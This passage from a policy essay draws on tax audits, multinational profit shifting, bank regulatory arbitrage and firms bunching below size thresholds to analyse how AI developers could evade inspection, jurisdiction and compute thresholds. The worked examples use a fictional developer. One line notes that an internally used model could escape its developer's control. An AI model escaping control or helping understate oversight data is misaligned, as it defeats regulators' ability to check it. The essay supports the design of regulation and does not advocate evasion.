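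Auten and Splinter's main objection concerns differences between auditors. The most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as the average one, so the IRS scales up its totals as if the most thorough auditors had done every audit. The 2021 version multiplied each taxpayer's detected amount by a nearly uniform factor. Auten and Splinter pointed out that people with large detected amounts had probably already had a thorough auditor who missed little, so the method attributed too much unreported income to them.

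Reck and colleagues agreed, but replied that the method also errs in the other direction. Suppose one auditor in ten finds all the missing income and the other nine find a fifth of it. Together they find 28%, so the uniform factor is about 3.6. The right factor is 1 for taxpayers audited by the thorough auditor and 5 for everyone else. The method therefore overestimates missing income for the first group and underestimates it for the second, and it isn't obvious which error matters more at the top.

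Among the other methods tried, adjusting each person's total income lowered the estimate for the top 1%, as Auten and Splinter had predicted, but adjusting each type of income separately left it about the same or raised it. The dispute is unresolved, since the bias may exist but nobody has shown that it is inevitable.

Auten and Splinter also thought 15% was a better guess than the authors' 20% for the under-reporting of business income. The evidence favors the authors' figure, since their new analysis of the S corporation audits gave about 19%.

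The critics had a stronger case on who receives the missing business income. Auten and Splinter wanted to use the pattern in the personal audits. Reck and colleagues rejected this because those audits so rarely checked a company's books, but they agreed that the question needed better evidence. They promised to examine S corporation data, which became the basis of the low estimate.

Guyton and colleagues have narrowed their claims over successive versions of the paper. In the 2021 version, they put under-reporting at more than 20% of income in the top 1%. In a later abstract, they said that accounting for sophisticated evasion raised the top 1%'s unreported income by 50%. In the December 2025 version, they give a wide range instead and criticize only the audit procedures of 2006 to 2013, adding that the problem may not be inherent to random audits.

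The two sides' estimates are now closer than their rhetoric suggests. With the IRS's scaling included, Guyton and colleagues attribute between 21.9% and 39.4% of unreported income to the top 1%. They put Auten and Splinter's figure at about 18%, while Splinter gave 16% in a note that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023). In the same note, Splinter criticised Piketty, Saez and Zucman for assigning the top 1% about half of unreported business income, well above even Guyton and colleagues' high estimate for unreported income as a whole.

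Part of the disagreement was about who counts as rich. A business owner who claims a huge false loss appears poor until an auditor disallows the loss. In the random audits, the bottom tenth by reported income accounted for 21% of all under-reporting. When Guyton and colleagues ranked everyone by corrected income instead, the bottom tenth accounted for only 1.4%. Both sides now make this correction.

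Iselin and Reck (2024) argue in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”* that Auten and Splinter's results still depend on the assumption that auditors are as good at finding violations in the top 1% as in the rest of the population, even though random audits missed about two-thirds of estimated under-reported income. Reck co-wrote the disputed paper, so he is hardly neutral. But the comment also finds that Piketty, Saez and Zucman's method probably overstates the growth of inequality, and the Tax Policy Center's *Measuring Income Inequality* likewise concludes that relying on audits tends to understate the top 1%'s share.

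Auten and Splinter's side has not conceded. In 2025 Splinter, with William Gorman and Jamie McGuire, estimated from random audits that noncompliance rates are four times higher in the poorest fifth than in the top 1%. The estimate may well be right for violations that auditors can find, but it can't settle an argument about violations that audits miss.

### What a clean inspection of an AI developer would mean

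An AI regulator that inspects every frontier developer and finds no violations will face the same ambiguity. How reassuring the result is depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Brackwater, the fictional developer, is hiding a violation. If inspectors would find the violation 80% of the time, a clean inspection cuts that chance to about 8%. If they would find it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 29%, so the inspection provides almost no evidence of compliance, even though the clean report would be the same.

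The regulator would therefore need to record what its inspectors examined as well as what they found. The IRS's procedures led its auditors to the personal return and seldom to the company or the foreign bank. An inspector who reads Brackwater's safety report and its own computer logs could likewise miss work done by a contractor or an overseas affiliate. Records from a cloud provider would be a better check, because Brackwater doesn't write them.

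Sending two audit teams to the same developer would also help. If one finds much more than the other, the weaker team is missing things. But if neither team can examine an affiliate, they will agree and both be wrong. The IRS's method of scaling up audit findings to match those of its best auditors has the same weakness, because it assumes that the best auditors find everything.

The strongest test of inspectors is to compare their findings with violations that the regulator knows about from another source. The IRS could do this because tens of thousands of people came forward, though only a few hundred of them had been through a random audit. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator may wait years for one whistleblower or leak that allows the same comparison, and one case would show very little.

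The regulator could create test cases instead. A developer could agree to hide a harmless, made-up incident in its records, with an outside body holding the answer, and inspectors would try to find the incident. Even a perfect score in a few tests would leave a lot of doubt. If inspectors found five out of five, the regulator could be 95% confident only that their true success rate was above about 55%. Thirty out of thirty would raise that figure to about 90%. The made-up incidents would also have to be hidden as well as a real violation, which is hard to guarantee when the developer has no motive to hide them.

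A small population does have advantages. The regulator can assign each developer the kind of specialists that the IRS's general random audits lacked. It can also randomly audit individual test results or training runs within a company. If Brackwater had falsified 20 of 400 safety test results, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false result. But if inspectors recognise only one false result in five, their chance of catching any falls to about 45%.

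This also assumes the list of 400 is complete. Inspectors can't draw a test that Brackwater left off the list, so they would need an independent count of the tests it ran, such as one based on the computing time the tests used.

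## Studies of multinational firms that choose their jurisdiction

A government can inspect a developer's work only if it has authority over that work, and a company that operates in several countries can partly choose which government has that authority. Multinationals have used this choice to lower their taxes, and banks have used it to avoid financial rules, mostly legally. How much they moved seems to have depended on whether they had to relocate real operations, such as staff and factories, or only change paperwork.

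### How a patent lowers a tax bill

Profit shifting means reporting profit in a low-tax country when the work that produced it happened elsewhere. Suppose a group of companies sells €100 million of medical scanners a year in a country with a 30% tax on profits. Making and selling them costs €60 million, so the group makes a profit of €40 million and pays €12 million in tax.

The group now transfers the patent on the scanner to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax. That subsidiary charges its sister company €35 million a year for using the patent. The sister company deducts the charge, which leaves it with €5 million of profit, on which it pays €1.5 million of tax. The subsidiary pays €1.75 million of tax on its €35 million. The group's total tax falls from €12 million to €3.25 million, although the same people still make the scanners in the same factory.

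Tax law generally requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. This works well for goods with a market price, such as steel or wheat. But if no outside company has ever licensed a patent, the corporate group that owns it has no market price to match and can defend a wide range of charges. Most profit shifting is therefore legal tax avoidance, or at least arguably legal.

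### How much profit moves

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, used government statistics on foreign-owned companies to estimate how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens worldwide. They compared how much profit foreign-owned and local firms made for each dollar they paid in wages. In Ireland in 2015, local firms made about 68 cents and foreign-owned firms made $8. Across all tax havens, foreign-owned firms were about eight times as profitable as local ones by this measure. In high-tax countries, they were slightly less profitable than local firms.

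The researchers then assumed that, without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms in each haven would be as profitable as local ones, and they counted the excess as shifted profit. This came to $616 billion, or 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries. A separate estimate, based on unusually large payments to havens for things like patents, management services and interest, gave $646 billion.

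The assumption is crude, since a foreign multinational may be more productive than a local firm. Tørsløv and colleagues roughly doubled the profitability they would expect from foreign firms, to allow for their size and productivity, and the estimate fell to $506 billion. When they made all their assumptions cautious, it fell to $369 billion, or 22% of multinationals' foreign profits. Their upper bound was 43%. The location of research doesn't explain the gap either, because only 8% of the research staff at American companies' foreign affiliates worked in havens.

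Blouin and Robinson argued in 2019 that estimates like these are too high because some American data count the same profit more than once as it passes through a chain of holding companies. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that they used different tables, which leave out income from owning other companies. That seems to answer the objection for their own estimate. Studies based on company accounts have the opposite problem of missing profits, because the main database of those accounts captured only 17% of multinationals' profits in 2012. It had no profits for Apple in the United States or in any tax haven.

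The $616 billion was 36% of multinationals' foreign profits but only about 5% of all corporate profits worldwide, because most companies earn most of their profit at home.

In the 1960s and 1970s, American companies' affiliates in tax havens were no more profitable than their affiliates elsewhere. A gap opened gradually, and by 2015 the haven affiliates made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, compared with 46 cents elsewhere. IGC's 2024 research review, *Corporate tax havens and their impact on development*, concluded that profit shifting was still rising after two decades of efforts to stop it.

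### Why authorities chase the wrong profits

Tax authorities have powers against profit shifting. Researchers on profit shifting point out on VoxEU that many countries have general provisions that make transactions illegal if their main purpose is to avoid tax. But tax authorities often use these powers against each other. *Externalities in International Tax Enforcement* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) examined every correction that the Danish tax authority made to prices between related companies, along with data from other countries. It found that high-tax countries concentrated their enforcement on transactions with other high-tax countries rather than with havens.

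An example shows why that can make sense for the authority. Suppose Denmark taxes profits at 22% and decides that a company should have reported another €10 million of profit there. Denmark collects €2.2 million wherever the profit was reported before. If it was reported in a country with a 30% tax, and that country accepts the correction, the company saves €3 million there. It gains €0.8 million overall and has no reason to object. If the profit was reported in a country with no corporate tax, the company loses the full €2.2 million and will probably contest the decision.

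The easy case brings Denmark the same revenue for less work, but the two governments together collect less than before. Tørsløv and colleagues conclude that such cases displace work on tax havens. Even a tax authority with excellent auditors could fail in this way, because the failure comes from what it gains from each case.

### Banks and lighter rules

A bank's lending is harder to move abroad than a patent, because the bank needs borrowers who will repay. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tracked bank claims, mainly loans and investments, from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Money tended to flow from countries with strict bank rules to countries with lighter ones. Inflows to the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities would be expected to grow about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than inflows to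 the country with the most. That is a large difference, since average growth was 2.9%.

Light rules were not enough on their own, however, and had a much stronger effect on inflows in developed countries and in places that protected property and creditors well. A typical improvement in creditors' rights raised the growth of inflows by about 6 points, far more than any of the differences in regulation did.

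Governments might also change their bank rules in response to money flowing in or out, which would reverse cause and effect. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out by examining changes over time and by predicting each country's rules from factors such as its latitude and ethnic make-up, and they still found the same pattern. I am cautious about latitude, which could affect lending in many other ways, but they also found that large banks from strict countries were more likely to open subsidiaries in lenient ones.

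American banks moved their swaps business far faster. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After swaps helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered stricter rules, and in 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) decided how far those rules applied abroad. They covered an American bank's foreign affiliate if the parent company guaranteed its swaps. Almost all these swaps were guaranteed at the time, so this must have seemed a safe test.

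Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, reported for Reuters that the five largest banks had removed the guarantees from hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. In the market where dealers trade euro interest rate swaps with each other, the monthly volume attributed to American banks fell from over $1 trillion to $125 billion in about a year and a half. The banks were still trading as much as before, but through London affiliates classified as European in the data.

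The banks said they had followed the law, and that foreign clients and exchanges would otherwise have stopped dealing with them. Some rules still applied, including the duty to report trades to a central database, and the Federal Reserve kept its authority over the banks' worldwide operations. But the CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, warned in American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury* that the practice might comply with the rules and still put the American parents at risk. Clients paid about the same prices as before, perhaps because they expected the parent to rescue its affiliate anyway. At least one client, however, signed only because its bank would otherwise have stopped trading with it.

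In 2015 Massad proposed a test that would be harder to escape. It would cover a foreign affiliate if the American parent included the affiliate's results in its own accounts, with or without a guarantee. But the proposal applied only to the collateral for swaps that don't go through a clearing house, according to *Double standards*, an article on Risk.net. Firms could still escape the other requirements by removing the guarantee.

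### Reports, substance tests and a minimum tax

Governments have tried three main ways of making profit shifting less attractive. One, in place since 2016, requires large multinationals to give tax authorities a country-by-country report of their revenue, profit, tax and staff. The scanner group's report would show €35 million of profit in a country where it might employ nobody. That helps an auditor decide where to look, but the patent charge may still be legal. Profit shifting kept rising after the reports began, although it might have risen faster without them.

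An economic substance test requires a company to have real staff, premises or spending where it reports its profit. If the scanner group could pass by hiring ten people at €100,000 each, it would spend €1 million to keep a tax saving of €8.75 million. A test with a fixed threshold is therefore weak against companies with large profits to protect.

The most ambitious reform is a 15% global minimum tax (Pillar Two) on groups with yearly revenue above €750 million. More than 135 countries and territories joined the plan behind it in 2021. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosted the negotiations. Under the central rule in its *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, a group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country and, where the rate is below 15%, owes a top-up tax to cover the difference.

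If the scanner group is large enough to be covered, it owes another 10% on the subsidiary's €35 million, or €3.5 million. This figure leaves out an allowance for payroll and physical assets, which would be small for a subsidiary that does little except own a patent.

| | No patent charge | With the charge | With the charge and Pillar Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in the 30% country | €12 million | €1.5 million | €1.5 million |
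| Tax in the 5% country | €0 | €1.75 million | €1.75 million |
| Top-up tax | €0 | €0 | €3.5 million |
| Total | €12 million | €3.25 million | €6.75 million |
| Saving from the charge | | €8.75 million | €5.25 million |

The minimum tax removes 40% of the saving in this example, so the group would still want to shift its profit.

The low-tax country can collect the €3.5 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If that country declines too, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". A low-tax country that refuses to raise its tax therefore gives the money to another government without saving the company anything.

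Havens have responded to this incentive. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, and that fewer than 10% of multinationals are leaving Guernsey because of the higher tax.

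This is good evidence that companies are paying more tax in havens, but poor evidence that they have stopped shifting profits, since a haven can tax only the profits that are still there. Speck also quotes Andrew Leahey, who suggests asking instead whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less incentive to shift profits. Nobody can answer that properly yet, and companies may be waiting to see how the rules work before they reorganise.

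### The American exemption

In June 2025 the G7 group of large economies announced that American multinationals would get separate treatment. Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026) notes that this followed Congress's decision to drop a proposed "revenge tax". The OECD published the details on 5 January 2026 in *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026).

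Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, a group can opt out of the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule if its parent's country already has suitable minimum taxes on domestic and foreign income. Only the United States qualified on the day of the announcement, according to RSM, an accounting network. Grant Thornton, another accounting firm, points out that the exemption covers financial years from 2026, so American groups still face the full rules for 2024 and 2025. Each country has to adopt the exemption. Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026) says the EU has confirmed that the exemption will apply.

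Domestic top-up taxes still apply to everyone. If the scanner group had an American parent, it would still owe the €3.5 million in a haven with such a tax. In a haven without one, no other country could collect the money under Pillar Two, and the group would face only America's own minimum tax. This could matter a great deal because American multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2015, compared with about a quarter for other countries' multinationals. The participating countries have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and check whether companies have moved their headquarters or put more profit into low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax.

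The same package tests substance more carefully than a pass mark does, because the tax breaks a company can use rise with its activity in a country. Countries can keep some tax breaks for real spending or production, up to 5.5% of the company's payroll there or of the depreciation on its physical assets there, whichever is greater. A subsidiary with a payroll of €1 million and no equipment could therefore use only €55,000 of tax breaks.

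### Where an AI rule applies

A government can apply an AI rule to training on its territory, to developers headquartered there, or to models sold there. A company can escape the first kind of rule by training elsewhere, the second by moving its headquarters, and the third by selling only in other countries.

| What the company does | Rule on training in the country | Rule on developers based there | Rule on models sold there |
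|---|---|---|---|
| Trains abroad through a subsidiary | Escapes | Covered, if the rule includes subsidiaries | Covered |
| Moves its legal headquarters abroad | Covered | Escapes, unless the rule also counts staff or management | Covered |
| Stops selling in the country | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| Uses the model only inside the company | Covered | Covered | Probably escapes |

The EU AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever they are trained, so Brackwater, the fictional developer, could not avoid the Act by training abroad and selling in France. A law that covered only training runs in California would stop applying to the company if it did all its training abroad.

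Sale is the hardest of the three for a company to give up. If a developer has €20 billion in yearly turnover, earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps half of that fifth as profit, leaving the EU would cost it €2 billion a year, so it should stay unless the rules cost more than that. A country that provides 1% of its sales could impose costs of only €100 million a year before the developer had reason to leave. Small countries will therefore struggle to regulate through sales unless they act together.

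The serious gap in a rule that starts at sale is internal use. Brackwater could keep its most capable model off the market and use it to write software or do research. The rule would then apply late or never, although the model could still escape its developer's control or help an employee do harm. The draft SAFE AI Act would close this gap by requiring developers to meet safety standards before internal use too. But that requirement depends on where the developer or site is, so a company could escape it by moving more easily than it could escape a rule about sales. A government would probably need both kinds of rule.

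### What a developer can and can't move

A frontier training run is much harder to relocate than a patent. It needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and chips that the United States will not license for every destination, although a company can rent chips abroad. Most small havens could not supply the 5 gigawatts that Belfield estimates for the largest run possible by 2030. Researchers may also be unwilling to move, whereas the haven affiliates of American multinationals needed very few of them.

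The bank evidence also suggests that developers would avoid places with weak courts or insecure property, since a data centre costs billions and a stolen model is hard to recover. I would therefore worry less about a lawless island than about a rich country with reliable power, good courts and deliberately light AI rules, which would serve developers roughly as London served the banks.

A company can quickly move legal ownership, contracts and finished models between countries. A developer could train a model in one country, assign it to a subsidiary in another and run it in a third. If the law then treated only the subsidiary as the developer, the penalty could shrink. The EU's maximum fine, for example, would fall from €600 million for a group with €20 billion in turnover to €15 million for a subsidiary with €10 million in turnover. The CFTC's experience suggests defining the developer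 by its consolidated accounts, because a company can quickly remove a guarantee but can't easily stop owning its subsidiaries.

Companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits, but most of that profit moved on paper. The figure is therefore a better guide to what would happen if an AI law depended on who owned a model than to how many training runs companies would move, and neither it nor the other tax figures are forecasts for AI.

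Governments could also copy Pillar Two's system of back-up claims. If the country where a developer trained its model didn't inspect it properly, the countries where it was sold could inspect it and charge the developer. That would reduce the benefit of moving to a lenient country. But tax havens adopted the top-up tax because it brought them billions, whereas inspecting AI models costs money and requires scarce experts. Even if a fee covered the cost, a government that wants the data centre might still not want to inspect.

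AI regulators could also pick easy cases, as tax authorities do. If legislators judge regulators by the number of reviews they complete, several might examine the same cooperative developer's public model while none investigates a model that a foreign affiliate uses internally. They would do better to agree in advance which regulator is responsible for each model.

The American tax exemption is probably the most worrying precedent. The strongest public models come from American companies, so a back-up system that exempted those companies would fail at most of its purpose. The United States won the exemption after threatening retaliation, and it could try the same with AI. European governments would have some leverage because they control access to a large market, but that leverage didn't prevent the tax exemption.

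## Firms that stay below a size threshold

A company can sometimes escape a rule without moving anything abroad, by staying below the size at which the rule applies or by reporting that it is below that size. Economists can estimate how many companies do this because they cluster just below the threshold. AI rules with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP create the same opportunity.

### How a crowd reveals avoidance

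Suppose a country inspects only factories with more than €10 million in yearly revenue. Large factories are rarer than small ones, so without the rule the number of factories should fall gradually as revenue rises. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly revenue | Factories expected without the rule | Factories observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| €9.4–9.6 million | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| €9.6–9.8 million | 102 | 102 | 0 |
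| €9.8–10.0 million | 100 | 140 | +40 |
| €10.0–10.2 million | 98 | 68 | −30 |
| €10.2–10.4 million | 96 | 86 | −10 |
| €10.4–10.6 million | 94 | 94 | 0 |

There are 40 extra factories just below the line and 40 missing just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Each €200,000 range of revenue would normally contain about 100 factories, so the first €80,000 above the line would normally contain about 40. Factories near the line therefore cut their revenue by roughly €80,000 on average. This average includes factories that made no cut, so the ones that did must have cut more.

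The method's weak point is that nobody can observe the numbers in the "expected" column. Researchers estimate them by fitting a smooth curve to companies far from the threshold, or by using data from years before the rule. They also can't tell from the count whether a factory sold less or lied about its sales.

### Spanish firms and closer tax inspection

Since 1995, Spain's tax authority has had a special unit for firms that report more than €6 million in yearly revenue. The unit has more and better-qualified auditors per firm, but firms just above and below the threshold face the same main taxes and reporting duties. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that firms cluster just below the threshold to avoid the unit.

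In the 2015 version of the paper, which covers 1995 to 2007, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that firms near the threshold cut their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. Those that responded cut it by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. Spain also taxed profits at a rate 5 percentage points lower for firms below a different revenue threshold, but firms did not cluster just below that one. They apparently cared more about the auditors than about the tax rate.

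Firms responded more strongly to the threshold where auditors had more records to check. Metal manufacturers, which sell mostly to other businesses, cut their reported revenue by more than €110,000 on average, compared with €60,000 to €70,000 for shops, restaurants and hotels. Auditors can check a sale to another business against the buyer's records, but a restaurant's customers rarely keep their receipts.

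The researchers checked whether firms had really shrunk by comparing their spending on materials and wages with their reported sales. Suppose a firm sells €6.4 million of goods and spends €5 million on materials (78% of sales) and €0.7 million on wages (11%). If it reports only €6 million of sales, these shares rise to 83% and 12%. Firms that had really shrunk to get below the line should have lower shares than the firms already there, because they would be more productive and need less of both inputs.

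Among Spanish firms, materials made up almost 80% of reported revenue just below the threshold and 78% just above it, which suggests that firms below it hid sales. But hiding sales alone would have raised the wage share too, and wages made up 10% of reported revenue below the threshold and 11% above it. The best explanation is that firms hid sales, exaggerated their material costs and paid some wages off the books, which saved payroll tax. Some firms may also have really shrunk, but shrinkage alone can't produce this pattern, so most of the response looks like evasion.

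Firms below the threshold reported taxable profits of about 5% of revenue, compared with about 6% for firms above it. The gap was just as wide among firms far from the threshold, which had no need to avoid the unit. Besides bunching, lighter inspection seems to have allowed more evasion even among firms that were genuinely small.

### Companies that keep their share value down

American companies have mostly used legal means to stay below size thresholds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an outside auditor to vouch for a company's internal financial controls. In the years that researchers have studied, this requirement applied only to companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that insiders don't own) of at least $75 million.

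Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, collected about 161,000 yearly figures for public float from company filings. Before 2003, the figures did not cluster just below $75 million. From 2003 to 2015, 257 more figures fell between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 expected, an excess of 19%. Companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million on average.

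Many of these firms stopped at $69–71 million, well below the $75 million threshold. Share prices fluctuate, so a company that aims for $74.9 million could end up above the threshold on the measurement date. However, too few companies were missing above the threshold to account for the extra ones below it. The numbers matched better when Dharmapala estimated the expected distribution from the years before the act.

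*Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) provides stronger evidence that the rules caused the bunching. It examines thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, and finds that companies bunched below each one only in the years it was in force. Companies mainly got below a threshold by replacing shares with debt, without changing their operations. Earlier studies that Dharmapala reviews found that companies cut investment and released bad news in the quarter that determined their float. The studies disagree about how companies lowered their float, but in both accounts it mostly did fall, so this is avoidance.

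### What happened when the merger line rose

American companies that plan a large merger must notify the government and wait before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold for notification from about $10 million to $50 million. Smaller mergers that harmed competition were still illegal, but companies no longer had to report them.

In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that still required notification. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries, which are less likely to harm competition, did not rise in the same way. The old rule had therefore deterred far more mergers than the authorities had blocked.

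The first estimate was probably too low. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, a follow-up by Wollmann, examined the 60% of deals whose price was never made public. Mergers between competitors rose after 2001 in this group too, and companies became more likely to keep the price secret. Including these deals raised the estimate of output affected by exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion.

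*New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Truth on the Market, 2019) objected, fairly at the time, that the first study had not shown that the extra mergers did any harm. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* later answered this objection for one industry by finding that exempt mergers between American dialysis providers led to worse care, as measured by hospital admissions and deaths.

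### How developers count training compute

A Spanish firm's revenue appears in its customers' accounts as well as its own. Training compute usually appears only in the developer's records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One uses the size of the model and its training data, as in the formula of six times parameters times tokens. The other uses the hardware:

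training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

Suppose Brackwater, the fictional developer, runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold, and at 38% it is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

Developers may choose either method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the number they report. A developer whose true total is 1.04 × 10^25 could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24. It must document its assumptions, so an inspector can at least check whether they were reasonable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) recommends requiring both estimates, because a large difference between them would suggest an error or a lie. This check takes little effort, but a developer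 who lied carefully could make the two estimates agree.

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model, and adds that compute to the total. California's rule is similar. If Brackwater trained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and later added 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the state's threshold.

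The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could normally use up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for a new model, without taking on those duties. Few companies make modifications this large. The European Commission calls the one-third test indicative and says it may change.

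### Could anyone see AI models bunching?

Nobody appears to have published a bunching test for AI models, and there is hardly enough public data for one. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026). By comparison, the Spanish study used data on 285,570 firms.

If there were also 30 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, three or four of them would fall between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. In that range, a developer could use the 30% margin to report a total on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Researchers would have to find about eight models there to be reasonably confident that the excess was not due to chance.

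Anyone looking for a cluster of models just below the threshold would also need accurate figures for training compute. Erben and colleagues say that among the leading developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek has shared detailed information about its training, so outsiders must estimate the rest. If their estimates are off by a factor of two, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and errors of that size would hide a real cluster. The lack of a visible cluster in public data is therefore almost no evidence that developers aren't avoiding the threshold. The test is even weaker at 10^26, where there are fewer models.

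The EU's AI Office could get better data. Studies of whether firms bunch just below a threshold need data from both sides of it, and providers must notify the Office only about models above it. But providers of smaller general-purpose models, roughly those above 10^23 FLOP, must keep technical documentation that includes the compute they used, and the Office can request it. Many open-source models are exempt, so the data would still have gaps.

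Even a clear cluster would need interpreting, because developers have several reasons to use less training compute.

| Why a model falls below the line | Would it happen without the rule? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trimmed the training run | No | Plans for a larger run; a crowd that moves when the line moves |
| The developer understated the total | No | Records from a cloud provider; two estimates that disagree |
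| Better algorithms need less compute | Yes | Lower compute at every size, with no crowd at the line |
| The developer trained the model on a larger model's output (distillation) | Usually | A larger model from which it learned |
| The model does more computation when it answers | Usually | A higher cost per answer |

The last two methods are harder to classify than the table suggests. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, and thresholds ignore computation during use, as Ansari points out. A developer that uses either method for commercial reasons also gains a legal advantage. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That would catch some false reports but also flag every developer with a better algorithm.

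The best evidence of avoidance could come from a change in the threshold. If the EU raised it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and a cluster of models below the old threshold disappeared while another formed below the new one, avoidance would be the obvious explanation, because better algorithms alone would not shift the cluster to match a legal change.

### Which developers would stay below

The Spanish firms that responded cut their reported revenue by less than 10%. A developer that planned to use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP could get below the EU's threshold of 10^25 with a similar cut, and would probably lose very little capability. One that planned to use 5 × 10^26 would have to cut its training compute by 98%. Bunching is therefore most likely among second-tier developers. The companies with the most capable models would lose too much by staying below the threshold, and would be more likely to dispute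 what counts toward it or to understate their total.

Developers can also spread training over several sites, though this is technically harder (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). This doesn't reduce the total compute that the EU or California counts, but it would weaken a rule based on the size of a single data centre or on what a single cloud provider could see.

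### Remedies from tax and merger law

One remedy is to **add up linked activities**, as the EU and California do with later training. The rule must also count everything relevant toward the total. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. Wollmann notes that many had gone unreported only because debt and deferred payments did not count toward a deal's value under the law. AI regulators will face the same problem whenever developers invent a training method that the definition leaves out.

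**Treating related companies as one** deals with firms that split themselves up on paper, a practice the Spanish tax authority has documented. California adds up affiliates' revenue, and the EU counts training that a contractor does on the provider's behalf. These rules work only if the regulator can find out who owns or pays whom. They may also miss two independent companies that each do part of the work under an ordinary commercial contract.

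Using two size tests can make a rule harder or easier to avoid, depending on whether a firm must stay below both thresholds or just one. From 1992 to 2008, an American company qualified for lighter disclosure only if its public float and its revenue were both below $25 million, as Ewens and colleagues describe. California's fullest duties apply only to developers above both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, so a developer can escape them by staying below either threshold. The revenue test does, however, spare small firms.

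The EU's second test strengthens its rule by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, even if the model falls below 10^25 FLOP. This should discourage firms from bunching just below the threshold, provided the Commission uses the power. The power also has a clear basis in the statute, unlike the Commission's earlier attempt to review mergers below the usual thresholds. In 2021 it encouraged national authorities to refer such mergers to it, but in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

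The last remedy is **updating the threshold**. Spain left its threshold at €6 million, and growth and inflation pushed more firms over it. The special unit's caseload rose from 11,107 firms in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, while its staff barely grew. The US threshold for reporting mergers has risen with national income since 2005, and Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* gives a recent figure of $134 million.

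Better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, which is a reason to lower AI compute thresholds. But the number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly, and a regulator can examine only so many, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it captures the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Developers would find it harder to stay just below a moving threshold because they couldn't be sure where it would be, but they would also find it harder to plan for compliance.

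Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

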